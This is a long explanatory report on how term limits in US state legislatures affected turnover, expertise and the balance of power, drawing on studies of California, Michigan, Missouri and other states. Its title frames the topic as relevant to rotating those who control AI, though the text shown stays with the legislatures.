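# How term limits in US state legislatures shifted power, and what that implies for rotating the people who control AI

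## What legislative term limits are and how influence is measured

A legislative term limit is a legal cap on how many terms or years a person may serve in a legislative chamber or in the legislature as a whole. Sixteen US states now have one. The caps remove elected members on a schedule but leave in place most of the others who take part in lawmaking, such as the staff who draft bills, the officials who run state agencies and the lobbyists who press for changes. The central question is therefore who gains influence when members must leave. Supporters expected ordinary voters to gain it, while opponents expected it to go to the people who stay.

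The same question arises wherever an organisation rotates its leaders but keeps their expert advisers. Such organisations could include the companies and governments that control powerful AI systems. State legislatures are useful for studying the question because they have had forced rotation since the 1990s.

### Adoption and repeal

The Articles of Confederation, which preceded the US Constitution, contained a limit on time in office, and since 1951 the Twenty-Second Amendment has held presidents to two full terms. Many states have also long limited their governors, but limits on state legislators mostly date from the 1990s. In *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures*, a review of the research, Niemi and Rulison (2011) connect the movement for these limits with a worry that career politicians had filled the legislatures and stopped responding to the public. Average turnover, the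 share of members who are new after an election, had fallen from over 50 per cent in the 1930s to under 25 per cent in the 1980s.

Most states that adopted legislative term limits did so between 1990 and 1994, and most used a ballot initiative. In the states that allow initiatives, citizens can collect signatures to put a law or a constitutional amendment to a statewide vote. Voters could therefore limit legislators' time in office without the legislators' approval.

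Campaigners also wanted term limits for Congress, and many states passed them. In 1995 the US Supreme Court ruled that states could not add qualifications for federal office, and four versions of a constitutional amendment failed to win the required two-thirds vote in the House of Representatives. That left state legislatures as the only American lawmaking bodies above the local level with compulsory term limits.

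*Impact of Term Limits Study Report* (Garty, Oban and Mitchell, 2026), written for the North Dakota legislature, counts 22 states that have enacted limits. Six of them lost their limits between 1997 and 2003. State supreme courts struck them down in Massachusetts, Oregon, Washington and Wyoming, and the legislatures of Idaho and Utah repealed theirs. The four courts objected to how the limits were enacted, not to the idea of a limit. In Massachusetts, Washington and Wyoming, for instance, the limits were ordinary statutes, and the judges held that a new qualification for office needed a constitutional amendment. North Dakota's voters approved limits in November 2022 with 63 per cent in favour, bringing the number of states with limits in force from 15 to 16.

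### How the limits differ

Term limits vary in strictness. When Niemi and Rulison surveyed the 15 states that had limits in 2011, the most common cap was eight years in a chamber, but some states set it as low as six and others as high as twelve. Several states have since changed their caps. Two other features matter as much as the number of years. A law may count service in each chamber separately or add the two together. It may also set either a lifetime limit or a consecutive one, which lets a legislator return after a break. In 2011, nine of the 15 states had consecutive limits.

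| State | Years allowed | How the years count | Consecutive or lifetime | Open to a member who reaches the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska | 8 | One chamber only (Nebraska has no second) | Consecutive | Run again after four years out |
| North Dakota | 8 in each chamber | Separately | Lifetime | Run for the other chamber |
| Oklahoma | 12 | Both chambers added together | Lifetime | Nothing further in the legislature |

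Few legislators may return to office under a consecutive limit, even though it looks much softer on paper than a lifetime limit. Ballotpedia's *Nebraska voters to decide on change to state legislative term limit* reported in 2025 that six Nebraska senators had returned after sitting out the required four years, in the nearly two decades since the limit took effect.

Counting service in each chamber separately seems to make more difference. Niemi and Rulison report that in states with limits of six to eight years, moves from the lower house to the upper became 150 per cent more frequent between 1994 and 2002. This did not happen in states with twelve-year limits or no limits. In more than twenty cases between 1994 and 2004, senators who had reached their limit came back as members of the lower house, which had not been seen before in some states. Where the chambers are counted separately,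 a "new" senator may therefore already have eight years of experience as a legislator. Turnover figures for a single chamber thus overstate the loss of experience, more so for senates than for lower houses.

### The attempts to loosen the limits in 2026

In 2026, legislators in Nebraska and North Dakota tried to extend how long they may serve. Both proposals would have changed the term limits rather than abolished them (CSG Midwest, *Capital Closeup*, 2025), but neither succeeded.

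The North Dakota proposal would have allowed up to 16 years in either chamber and stopped part-terms from counting towards the cap. Two members of the committee that had sponsored the 2022 measure challenged the proposal in court. On 25 June 2026 the state's Supreme Court ruled for them unanimously and told the secretary of state to keep the proposal off the November ballot (Carmenaty, 2026, *North Dakota Supreme Court tosses ballot measure, finding term limits proposal unconstitutional*). The 2022 measure's drafters had foreseen that legislators would want to change the limits on their own careers, and the court relied on a clause in that measure that bars the legislature from proposing any such amendment.

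In November 2026, Nebraska voters rejected a proposal to allow legislators a third consecutive four-year term (Wendling 2026, *Election 2026 by the numbers in Nebraska*). NewsBreak's *Nebraska voters soundly reject proposal to extend legislative term limits* gave an unofficial count, as of 10 p.m. on election night, of 290,202 against and 69,100 in favour, or about 81 per cent against. The final percentage may differ, because those figures cover fewer than half of the 752,061 ballots cast in the election, an unofficial total cited by Cohen in *Nebraska voters rejected two measures to legalize online sports betting*.

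Nebraskans had already rejected the same change in 2012, when about 65 per cent voted against it, according to Ballotpedia's *Nebraska Amendment 3, Term Limits Amendment (2012)*. The original limit passed in 2000 with 55.8 per cent, so public support does not appear to have fallen after two decades under it. Legislators see the matter differently. Wendling reported that Nebraska's senators sent the 2026 proposal to the ballot by 39 votes to 10.

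### Who shares power with legislators

Researchers who study term limits usually ask about the balance of power, meaning the relative influence of legislators, governors, agencies, staff, party leaders and lobbyists over what becomes law and how it is carried out. Niemi and Rulison cite a 2007 count of 7,382 state legislators, served by roughly 35,000 staff, in 99 chambers that range from 20 to 400 seats.

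Some members of a chamber have more power than others. Party leaders, such as the speaker of a lower house, typically influence who gets which committee post and which bills come to a vote. Committee chairs run the hearings where members examine bills in detail. Nonpartisan staff draft bills, estimate costs and explain procedure for all members. Partisan staff work for one party's members or for a single leader, and advise on tactics as well as substance.

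Outside the legislature, the governor normally proposes a budget and may veto bills. State agencies carry out the laws, write many of the detailed rules and hold much of the information about how programmes are working. Lobbyists represent companies, unions, local governments and causes, and many have worked on an issue for longer than any member of the committee they are lobbying.

A term limit does not change these people's legal powers. The legislature keeps its formal authority, the recognised right to decide. Real authority, or effective control over the decision, may move, and it often lies with whoever has the relevant information. Much of that information is institutional memory, meaning knowledge of past decisions, procedures and programmes held by people or records that outlast any one member. If no one on a committee remembers why a hospital funding formula takes the form it does,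 its members must ask somebody, and their choice of whom to ask is one way influence could shift.

How far term limits shift power may depend on the kind of legislature. Legislative professionalism is the degree to which serving in a legislature resembles a full-time job with staff, and researchers measure it by salary, session length and staff resources. Legislatures range from part-time "citizen" bodies, whose members keep other jobs, to bodies that resemble the US Congress. The same eight-year cap could remove less expertise from a part-time legislature, which may never have built up much.

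### The gap between adoption and the first forced departures

Term-limit laws usually count only service after adoption, so current legislators don't have to leave immediately. Nebraskans voted for their limit in 2000, and it took effect in 2006. North Dakotans voted for theirs in 2022, and Garty and colleagues give projections that it will affect 34 per cent of sitting members in 2028 and 51 per cent in 2030.

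The delay is a nuisance for campaigners, but it helps researchers separate the effects of anticipating term limits from the effects of losing experienced members. During the gap, members know that their careers in the chamber have an end date. As long as the veterans are still there, a change in behaviour in those years points to anticipation rather than inexperience. Changes that appear only once the forced departures begin and newcomers replace the veterans are more likely to come from lost knowledge and relationships.

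A last-term effect is a change in a legislator's behaviour that occurs because she cannot seek re-election, as distinct from a change caused by inexperience. A member in her eighth year under an eight-year cap knows the job well but faces no further election in that chamber. Her successor still has to learn the job and has a campaign ahead. Training for new members would therefore not fix an experienced member's neglect of committee work in her last term.

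The separation is imperfect. Niemi and Rulison report that members in some states leave early when a better opening appears, so legislatures start losing experience during the gap. How many leave early depends on the terms of the law, the state's earlier turnover, the other offices available and the timing of redistricting. The first departures can also come all at once, because the limit started counting on the same day for every long-serving member. In Michigan's lower house, 60 per cent of members were new in 1998, though some of the members they replaced could have stayed. A study of the first year or two after such turnover may measure effects that later fade.

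### How researchers measure influence

Nobody can observe influence directly, and researchers have relied on three kinds of evidence about it.

Reputational surveys measure influence by asking insiders who they think has it. Some have asked legislators in states with and without term limits. Others have asked staff, lobbyists and reporters how their legislature had changed over about ten years. Surveys can use the same questions in every state, and they can pick up informal influence that isn't documented. Their main weakness is that they record beliefs about influence, which may be wrong. Predictions about who would gain from term limits were widely publicized, and a respondent who has heard for years that lobbyists would take over may report that they have. Respondents also have positions to defend, and they may rate the same level of influence differently, some as "very influential" and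 others as "somewhat".

Records such as budgets, bills and votes don't depend on people's opinions of who has influence. A researcher can compare the budget that a governor proposed with the one that the legislature passed and treat the difference as a sign of legislative independence. But the difference is hard to interpret, because records show the outcome of a bargain and seldom how it was reached. A legislature that changes little may be weak, it may agree with the governor, or it may be so strong that the governor wrote the budget to suit it.

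Interviews and case studies come closest to showing how power shifts. A committee clerk can describe how a new chair let an agency rewrite a bill, and some research teams have compared a state that has term limits with a similar state that doesn't. But these studies cover only a few states, and their findings depend on whom the researchers interviewed. People who worked in a capitol before term limits may also remember that period as better than it was.

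A finding is more convincing when these methods agree, since their errors differ. With all of them, however, researchers still have to separate the effect of the limits from the effects of everything else that happened in the same years. They usually use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. As an invented example, suppose that State A adopts term limits and State B does not, and that researchers measure the share of the governor's proposed spending that each legislature alters.

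| Invented figures | Before limits | After limits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A (adopts limits) | 20% | 12% | −8 points |
| State B (no limits) | 16% | 13% | −3 points |

Difference-in-differences uses the 3-point fall in State B to estimate how far State A would have fallen without term limits. A recession, for example, might have left both legislatures little room to change anything. The estimated effect of the limits is therefore −8 − (−3), or −5 points. An analyst who looked only at State A would attribute all 8 points to the limits, while one who compared the two states only in the later period would find a 1-point gap and conclude that the limits hardly mattered.

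The answer depends on the assumption that the two states would have changed in parallel without the limits. Researchers can check whether they did so in earlier years, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. They must also decide when "after" begins. If they count from adoption, they will combine the years when legislators were only anticipating the limits with the years after newcomers replaced them, and a real effect of the departures may look smaller than it was.

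The way states adopted limits makes the assumption harder to satisfy. States with ballot initiatives adopted limits far more often than states without them. Niemi and Rulison explain that incumbents are unlikely to restrict their own chances of re-election where voters can't do it for them. A simple comparison of states with and without limits is therefore largely a comparison of states with and without initiatives, and the initiative can itself weaken a legislature. Voters who can cap terms can also cap taxes or fix spending by law, which leaves legislators with less of the budget to control. Difference-in-differences removes any such gap that stays constant over time, but not the effect of a tax cap that voters passed in the same years as the term limit. Comparing states with limits only to other initiative states reduces the problem. So does comparing them to the six states that adopted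 limits and then lost them, because support for limits there was also strong enough to produce a law.

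## What supporters and opponents predicted

In the early 1990s, supporters and opponents of term limits were both guessing at the effects, because no state legislator had yet left office under the new caps. Mark Petracca, a political scientist who nonetheless sympathised with the movement, acknowledged in *Why Political Scientists Oppose Term Limits* (1992) that the data for a confident judgement did not exist. Both sides feared that legislators would come to depend on lobbyists and officials. Supporters blamed long service, which gives legislators a career to protect, while opponents blamed inexperience, which leaves them needing other people's knowledge.

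The dispute did not follow party lines. When North Dakotans voted on term limits in 2022, the Associated Press reported that the Republican governor supported the measure, a Republican legislator led a group opposing it, and many lawmakers of both parties had spoken out against it. U.S. Term Limits, a national campaign group, had given more than $810,000 over two years to get the measure to the voters, while opponents had raised just over $40,000.

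### The supporters' argument

George Will, a conservative newspaper columnist, opposed term limits for years before he wrote a book in favour of them. He explained the change in an interview, C-SPAN's *Restoration* (1992). His complaint was "careerism": people now enter legislatures intending to stay, and modern government gives them subsidies and regulations with which to buy the support they need. He wanted limits for Congress, as did most of the movement's best-known writers, but campaigners made much the same case in the states. It has five premises:

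1. Legislators who can stay indefinitely tend to put re-election first, and they use public money and favours to secure it.
2. The longer they stay, the more they absorb the outlook of the officials and lobbyists around them.
3. A lobbyist's relationship with a member is worth more the longer she will be in office, so a fixed departure date lowers its value.
4. Where seniority decides who chairs committees, the longest-serving members control which bills reach a vote.
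5. Members who expect to return to private life can afford to lose an election, so they can judge a bill on its merits.

Supporters concluded that a cap on terms would weaken lobbyists and agencies, spread power among members and free legislators to act for the public.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave the fullest account of how serving in office changes a person. Its essay *Term Limits and the Need for a Citizen Legislature* argues that members of Congress spend their working and social lives among people who spend public money and regulate others, and that few resist this "culture of ruling". The essay cites Aaron Steelman, who examined 31 tax and spending proposals and found that junior Republicans were more than twice as likely as senior ones to vote for cuts. This is weak support for the argument because Steelman compared different people, and the Republicans who entered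 Congress in the mid-1990s may have been keener on cuts from the start.

A former member of Congress can earn a good living as a lobbyist because she can call on old friends who are still in office. The political scientist Greg Weiner argued in *A Madisonian Reform* (2019) that under term limits, those friendships would have less time to form and the friends would soon leave office too. The same reasoning applies to a lobbyist who has never held office. If he needs two years to win the trust of a committee chair who stays for twenty, he has eighteen years to use it, but under an eight-year cap he has at most six. Weiner thought term limits would do more than the existing lobbying rules, which restrict the sale of influence without reducing its value.

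Cato argues that seniority adds to the problem by concentrating power in the members who are hardest for voters to remove. Committee chairs in Congress had for decades served about 20 years on average, and the system favoured politicians from the least competitive districts. A lobbyist trusted by one such chair hardly needed the trust of other members. Under term limits, no one could chair a committee for that long, and newer members would have a say in what it considered.

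Supporters argued that voters rarely get a real chance to remove a legislator, answering the objection that they can already do so at the next election. This Is Common Sense's *Bad for Monopolists* cites Idaho's 2000 election, in which 66 per cent of the state senators and half of the lower house won without an opponent. A nurse who voted for North Dakota's limit told the Associated Press that with longtime incumbents, "familiarity keeps them there".

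Supporters disagreed about what kind of legislator they wanted. Cato hoped for citizens who would treat office as a leave of absence from their real jobs. It quoted Petracca's argument that professional expertise distances experts from their clients, and that representatives should not be distant from their voters in this way. Will wanted more distance, so that members could refuse their constituents and cast unpopular votes, because defeat would not end the only career they had planned. Weiner considered the citizen legislator a romantic ideal. He expected limits to attract ambitious people who wanted to use power quickly, and he didn't mind if they were career politicians.

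These differences affect what would count as a failure. *Term Limits and the Dismantling of State Legislative Professionalism*, a 2005 book by the political scientist Thad Kousser, cites a study of three California elections in which between 50 and 69 per cent of the lower-house members who had reached their limit ran for another office. This is a serious problem for Cato's case, because members seeking another office have not returned to private life and still need donors and allies, but it is less of a problem for Weiner's.

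Supporters also disagreed about the length of the cap. Cato wanted six years in the House of Representatives, arguing that twelve would amount to a "mini-career". Will preferred twelve, according to *Will Supports Term Limits*, Gell's report of a speech at Harvard. Will also admitted that any cap would end the careers of some excellent legislators. He named two senators he admired, Daniel Patrick Moynihan and John Danforth, and dedicated his book to them and their wives.

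### The opponents' argument

Opponents argued that legislators need time to learn the job. Brookings' *Five Reasons to Oppose Congressional Term Limits* describes policymaking as a profession in which experience matters, as it does in any other. A North Dakota voter who opposed her state's limit told the Associated Press that most lawmakers spend their first term trying to figure things out. Under an eight-year cap with four-year terms, the first term would be half the time a member could serve in the chamber.

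The University of Vermont's *Legislative Term Limits* points out that lobbyists face no limit on their service, so they can keep building expertise and contacts. Most governors do face limits, but they can draw on the whole executive branch. Inexperienced legislators must chair committees and lead their parties almost at once, so they turn to lobbyists and to the legislature's professional staff.

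A legislator who lacks knowledge must get it from other people, who gain influence by choosing what to tell her. Suppose that a new committee chair wants to replace the company that provides health care in her state's prisons. Officials at the prisons agency tell her that a change would take two years and put patients at risk. They may be right, or they may just prefer the current company. A chair who had handled the last two contracts would know which questions to ask. The new chair can accept the officials' account or ask someone else, perhaps a lobbyist for a rival company. Either way, she chooses among options that someone else has set out, even if no one lies to her or bribes her.

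The worry is older than state term limits. American Heritage's *Term Limits Not Again* quotes Gouverneur Morris, a framer of the US Constitution, who feared that compulsory rotation would leave the country "governed by the scholars [pupils] and not by the masters".

Bradford Fitch, a former head of the Congressional Management Foundation, argued in the Times Leader that legislators forced out by term limits often become lobbyists themselves. If he is right, a cap mostly moves expertise from public to private employment rather than destroying it. Weiner, by contrast, expected a former member's contacts to lose their value as her friends left office. Fitch was thinking of her knowledge of issues and procedure, which newcomers would need more than her old colleagues had.

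Some opponents object instead to how term limits affect legislators' motives. James Madison wrote in a 1783 letter that a ban on reappointment removes a powerful motive for serving well, a problem called the last-term effect. Parker argued similarly in *Congress and the Rent-Seeking Society* that career legislators who break the rules risk everything they have invested in public life, whereas amateurs have little to lose. Will had thought that having little to lose would free members to resist special interests, but Parker thought it would free them to serve those interests.

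Many political scientists sided with the opponents, often in strong terms. Petracca quotes Norman Ornstein, of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that under term limits "only bums will run, only bums will rule". Nelson Polsby, a scholar of Congress, made the prediction about power in a newspaper article headlined "It'll Shift Power to the Unelected". Petracca was suspicious of his colleagues' motives, noting that they had spent decades encouraging states to build professional legislatures and that most were liberals who worried about losing Democratic incumbents. But he granted that many of their arguments had merit.

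Weiner answered the objection about expertise by arguing that if twelve years are too few to learn how to govern, government has become too complicated for self-government and should be simplified. He also cited Madison's view that two years are enough to learn what a legislator must learn in office. However, a newcomer must deal with the government that exists when she arrives, and a promise to simplify it later won't help her question an agency about a contract.

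### Weber on officials and their political masters

The German sociologist Max Weber described the problem that opponents raised in his early twentieth-century work on bureaucracy. He compared the "political master" of a bureaucracy to an amateur facing an expert, the trained official who works inside the administration. Weber thought this held whether the master was a voting public, a parliament, an elected president or a hereditary king.

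In his account, officials have power over their masters because they know more and keep much of what they know secret. They welcome a poorly informed parliament, and they resist when its members try to learn from their own experts. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued decrees to abolish serfdom, and his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Otto von Bismarck, as German chancellor, spent years making his ministers dependent on him. When he retired, he was surprised that they carried on as if nothing had changed.

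Weber only partly supports the case against term limits. The kings he described ruled for life and were still dilettantes compared with their officials, so long service alone is not enough to match an official's expertise. Opponents must therefore also argue that a legislator who spends ten or fifteen years on one subject learns enough to challenge the officials who work on it. This is plausible for a committee specialist, but less so for a member who moves from one committee to another.

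Weber also denied that being indispensable makes a group powerful. He observed that some economies depended on slaves, yet the slaves did not rule. Opponents of term limits must therefore show not only that new legislators consult staff and agencies more often, but also that this changes the legislators' decisions.

Weber also described defences that don't depend on long service. Rulers set up councils in which experts had to argue against one another, so that no single adviser could control what the ruler knew. Weber thought that a constitutional king could control his officials better than an absolute one, because public criticism gave him a second source of information. He also believed that only businesses, in their own field, knew more than the officials, because they lose money when they get their facts wrong. By this reasoning, a new legislator who hears from an agency and several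 competing lobbyists may be in a better position than one who hears only from the agency.

Supporters could also draw on Weber, who saw short terms and the refusal to demand special expertise from candidates as ways democracies try to keep officials from becoming a closed and powerful group. Supporters extended the same suspicion of officials to legislators who had served so long that they resembled permanent officials themselves.

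### The case for moderate effects

After two decades of term limits, Niemi and Rulison concluded that the limits were neither the "panacea" that the keenest advocates had promised nor the "disaster" that the harshest critics had feared. One reason to expect moderate results is that a cap may have opposing effects. New members need more information from lobbyists, for instance, but the old friendships between lobbyists and powerful veterans are gone. Another reason is that legislatures can adapt by training new members, hiring experienced staff and picking future leaders early.

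Kousser gave this middle view a prediction of its own. He treated term limits and legislative professionalism as opposite answers to the question of whether lawmakers should be temporary servants or full-time professionals. From the 1960s, many states chose professionals. In 1966, for example, California's voters passed a measure that let legislators greatly increase their pay and the length of their sessions. Kousser reasoned that term limits should undo whatever those reforms had brought. If higher pay and longer sessions had made a legislature more independent of the governor, term limits should make it less so.

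Kousser compares Ohio and Indiana, neighbouring states whose legislatures differed widely in professionalism. Ohio's legislature met for almost twice as long, paid its members 50 per cent more and gave them three times as many staff. Ohio had an eight-year limit in each chamber, while Indiana had no limits. By Kousser's reasoning, Ohio's limit should have harmed its legislature more than the same limit would have harmed Indiana's.

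Staff complicate this prediction. Professional legislatures have larger staffs, who don't leave when the members do and could preserve much of what departing members knew. A professional legislature might therefore lose more expertise among its members and still cope better. Whether that would protect the legislature's influence depends partly on whether the staff serve the members or start to lead them.

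### What would count against each view

The three views differ on whether expertise fell, who filled any gap, and whether the limits themselves or details of their design caused the result.

| Disputed point | Result that would count against supporters | Result that would count against opponents | Result that would count against the moderate view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did expertise fall? | Members under limits still know much less than members elsewhere after several years in office | Members under limits soon know as much as members elsewhere | Professional and part-time legislatures lose the same amount |
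| Who filled the gap? | Governors, agencies, staff or lobbyists gain at the legislature's expense | Power moves only among members, from senior to junior | One group takes over in every state, or no group gains in any |
| Did the limits or their design cause it? | Short caps shift more power to outsiders than long caps do | The shift disappears under long caps or with better staffing | The shift is just as large whatever the cap and the staffing |

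The opponents' argument requires a fall in expertise, but that alone doesn't prove it. Supporters could accept that new members know less but deny that anyone takes advantage of this, or say that the lost knowledge was of the wrong kind. Cato made a claim like the second about the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, when the US government had to rescue depositors at failed lenders. Experienced legislators had expanded federal deposit insurance while deregulating the industry, and Cato thought a Congress picked by lottery would have refused to do this. Nobody can test that claim, but researchers can test whether members under term limits understand bills and procedures less well, and for how long.

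Opponents predicted that governors, agencies, staff and lobbyists would gain power. This prediction is hard to refute because a rise in any one group's influence could look like confirmation. But the groups are also rivals, so each needs its own test. If a governor gains control of the budget, for example, a lobbyist whose power came from an old friendship with the budget committee's chair may lose influence. Weiner accepted one of these tests for his own side when he wrote that the question is whether limits make legislatures more powerful in relation to governors.

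Reviewers of the research have disagreed about whether term limits shifted power away from legislators. The Cato Institute concluded that limits had not strengthened interest groups, state bureaucracies or legislative staffs, contrary to critics' predictions. Niemi and Rulison concluded in 2011 that limits weaken the legislature relative to other policymakers, but found the effect on lobbyists less clear. The later review deserves more weight because it covers far more experience. Cato counted just over 700 seats affected by the end of 2000, while Niemi and Rulison could cite more than 2,200 legislators forced out between 1996 and 2010.

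The same timing problem affects the question of how long limits should be. Kousser noted that when he was writing, none of the twelve-year limits had yet removed anyone. The earliest findings therefore come from states with caps of six or eight years and provide little evidence about the twelve years that Will preferred. If harm appears under six-year caps but not under twelve-year ones, that would count against Cato's preference for short limits but not against Will's version. It would also count against opponents who object to any cap on the ground that it shifts power.

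### Who gained, and whether that is bad

People can agree on the evidence about who gained influence and still disagree about whether the change is bad, which is a moral question. If term limits did move power from legislators to governors, Will would see a failure, because he wanted to restore Congress as the first branch of government and thought the presidency had grown too large. Someone who believes that one elected leader should answer for the whole budget might welcome the same result.

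Which group gained power also matters, because each answers to someone different. Voters can remove a governor who seeks another term. Agency officials answer to the governor, at least formally, while nonpartisan staff answer to the legislature and lobbyists answer to their clients. Polsby's phrase "the unelected" covers all of them except the governor, but a legislator who relies on her own staff has given up much less than one who relies on a company that wants a contract.

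Some supporters judge term limits by their effect on policy. Cato welcomed research suggesting that less professional legislatures spend less, and Petracca observed that many advocates like anything that makes it harder for government to act quickly. These supporters might accept a weaker legislature, or even see it as an advantage.

Opponents also have an objection that doesn't depend on whether lobbyists and agencies gain influence. Petracca quotes Thomas Mann, later of the Brookings Institution, who called limits on congressional terms "basically antidemocratic" because they stop voters from keeping a representative they want.

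## Whether legislators lost expertise

Opponents of term limits argue that a cap leaves legislators knowing too little to question other people's advice. Lost expertise can mean fewer years served, less knowledge or less effort, and these don't always occur together. Years served are easy to count, and they are bound to fall where members used to stay longer than the cap allows. Knowledge of policy and procedure matters more to the argument but is much harder to measure, so researchers usually infer it from interviews and from how committees handle bills. Researchers can gauge effort, or what a member does with her knowledge, from bills, committee work and attendance at votes.

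### How a cap shortens average service

Turnover figures can understate the loss of experience, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a chamber has two-year terms and turnover of 20 per cent, so 80 per cent of its members stay at each election. Once the membership has settled into this pattern, 80 per cent of members at the start of any term have completed at least one earlier term, 64 per cent at least two, 51 per cent at least three, and so on. Adding up the whole series (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + ...) gives an average of four completed terms, or 8 years.

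Now suppose the state adopts a four-term cap, and members who may still run return at the same rate as before. For every 100 newcomers, 80 return for a second term, 64 for a third, about 51 for a fourth and none for a fifth.

| Terms already completed | Years already served | Members for every 100 newcomers | Share of the chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 34% |
| 1 | 2 | 80 | 27% |
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 22% |
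| 3 | 6 | 51.2 | 17% |
| Total | | 295.2 | 100% |

Turnover is now 100 ÷ 295.2, or about 34 per cent. Average prior service is (80 × 2 + 64 × 4 + 51.2 × 6) ÷ 295.2, or about 2.5 years. Turnover has risen by 14 percentage points, but average experience has fallen by more than two-thirds because the cap removes the veterans. Without it, 41 per cent of members had served for at least eight years, and a few very long careers pulled the average up. With a cap of three terms, the limit for lower-house members in California and Michigan in the 1990s, the same calculation gives turnover of 41 per cent and average service of 1.7 years.

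Real members may not behave this way. Some leave early, and others may find it easier to keep their seats than before, since a challenger can wait for the seat to open instead of running against a sitting member. The calculation also leaves out service in the other chamber.

### Measured changes in turnover and experience

Moncrief, Niemi and Powell (2004), in *Time, Term Limits, and Turnover*, tracked the membership of every state legislature from the mid-1980s to 2002. *Churn, Baby, Churn!*, Wilson Quarterly's summary of the study, reports that in states where limits had begun to matter, newcomers made up nearly 31 per cent of lower-house members in the 1990s, up from 25 per cent in the 1980s. In the upper houses, the share rose from 21 to 26 per cent. Turnover kept falling in states without limits, so a nationwide trend doesn't explain the rise.

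These increases are smaller than the one in the example, partly because the 1990s include several elections held before the limits forced anyone out. They are also modest by historical standards. Moncrief (2005) notes in *Term Limits and Turnover in State Legislatures* that turnover in the middle of the twentieth century averaged 45 per cent in lower houses and 40 per cent in senates. Legislatures have therefore worked with more newcomers than most term-limited ones had in the 1990s. But this should only partly reassure supporters of term limits, because, according to Moncrief, the high turnover led many observers to worry that legislatures could not act as equal partners of the governor and the courts.

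Missouri's limit of eight years in each chamber forced many members out of the lower house, even though average service there had been shorter than that. *Missouri Case Study* (Richardson, Valentine and Stokes, 2004) found that the average peaked at just under seven years in 1991–92. The chamber had many members with four years or less and a small group with 16 or more, most of them in the leadership. In 2002, when the limit first had its full effect on the lower house, 73 of the 163 members could not run again. New members won 90 seats, or 55 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent at most elections in the 1980s and 1990s. Redistricting and a shift among voters towards the Republicans also contributed to the turnover.

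Experience matters most in committee chairs. In *Adapting to Term Limits*, Cain and Kousser (2004) examined 11 major committees in California, where Proposition 140, a 1990 ballot measure, had set lifetime limits of six years in the Assembly (the lower house) and eight in the Senate. Between 1979 and 1990, chairs had held their posts for an average of 5.7 years in the Assembly and 5.6 in the Senate at the start of a session. By 1997–2000, the averages had fallen to 2.5 and 4.2. Part of the Assembly's decline dates from the mid-1990s, when Republicans briefly took control and replaced long-serving Democratic chairs, and Cain and Kousser did not attribute that part to term limits.

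They also found that Senate and Assembly chairs had once had similar total experience in the legislature, but by the late 1990s Senate chairs had nearly four times as much. In both houses, members typically sat on a committee for not much more than one two-year session before chairing it. Members were moving quickly between committees instead of specialising, so even an experienced chair might know little about her committee's subject.

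### Bill screening in California

One of a committee's main jobs is to stop weak bills before they take up the whole chamber's time. If term limits had reduced members' knowledge, committees might do this less often. Cain and Kousser tested this with a random sample of 1,888 bills that went to the judiciary, natural resources, labour and education committees of each house. They used two sessions from before the limits and two from after, matched by party control. For example, they paired 1987–88 with 1997–98 because both sessions had a Democratic legislature and a Republican governor.

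| Committees in | Bills from | Share of bills that died, before limits | Share that died, after limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | Assembly | 36.3% | 23.3% |
| Assembly | Senate | 16.8% | 12.4% |
| Senate | Senate | 28.9% | 23.3% |
| Senate | Assembly | 13.0% | 6.3% |
| Both houses | Both houses | 23.8% | 16.5% |

The overall fall, from 23.8 to 16.5 per cent, is unlikely to be due to chance. Inexperienced members may fail to recognise a bad bill, or members who will soon leave may let a colleague's bad bill through because they need his goodwill now and will be gone when the law goes wrong. To separate these explanations, Cain and Kousser compared the two houses. Assembly members were new but could serve as many as 14 years in the legislature, while senators were experienced but close to leaving. Screening fell by 8.4 percentage points in the Assembly's committees and by 6.2 in the Senate's,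 and they concluded that inexperience was the main cause.

That conclusion is less secure than it looks. Senate committees had killed fewer bills to begin with, and the proportional declines are almost the same, at 32 per cent in the Assembly and 30 per cent in the Senate. Proposition 140 also cut the legislature's budget, and many expert staff left, so committees may have screened less because they had lost advisers as well as veteran members.

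Cain and Kousser also compared individual committees. The Assembly's judiciary committee stopped 35.6 per cent of the sampled bills in 1979–80, when its chair, Jack Fenton, was in his eighth Assembly term. It stopped 15 per cent in 1997–98 under Martha Escutia, who had never served on the committee before. The labour committee stopped 23.3 per cent under Bill Lockyer, an Assembly member since 1972, and 14 per cent under Darrell Steinberg, who was in his first term. These cases fit the inexperience explanation, but there are only two, and Cain and Kousser picked the committees because their later chairs were so new.

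A lower kill rate is not bad in itself, since some of the bills that committees used to stop may have deserved to pass. The changes made to bills after they left committee are more telling. Committees amended about half of the bills they approved in both periods, but the share changed again on the floor rose from 34.6 to 40.7 per cent. Senators also became more likely to replace the whole text of an Assembly bill with a different proposal, which happened to 3.1 per cent of the bills introduced in the Assembly in 1993–94 and 5.8 per cent in 1997–98. Either bills were leaving committees in worse shape, or other legislators had stopped trusting the committees' work.

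Two of Cain and Kousser's results count against a loss of expertise, and opponents of term limits predicted neither. Assembly members first elected in 1996 got just over half of their bills through both houses, about the same as the class of 1986. Laws did not become simpler either, and on some measures Senate bills became 25 to 50 per cent more substantial, although Cain and Kousser had expected laws to become shorter and narrower. But both results are weak evidence about what members know, because a legislator can pass a long bill that someone else wrote, and a few newcomers admitted that lobbyists had supplied nearly all of their first-year bills.

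Cain and Kousser's interviews give a better idea of which knowledge was missing. Most new members thought they could learn procedure fairly quickly. Policy and the budget took much longer, and learning to deal with colleagues and lobbyists took longest. One Assemblywoman discovered that members would demand changes to her bill, get them, and vote against it anyway, which she had not been taught in any training course. She had also worked hard to understand the state's water policy and decided she would "need ten years to learn enough to make a difference", but the limit gave her six in that house. Another member said they had only begun to be effective at the end of their third term, the last one allowed.

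### What Michigan's members knew and whom they asked

Michigan adopted the same six- and eight-year lifetime limits as California, and researchers at Wayne State University followed its legislature for longer than anyone has followed another state's. *Implementing Term Limits*, by Sarbaugh-Thompson and Thompson, draws on thirteen years of research and 460 interviews with legislators. The team interviewed members who served before the limits and members who came after, so it could compare how the two groups understood the job.

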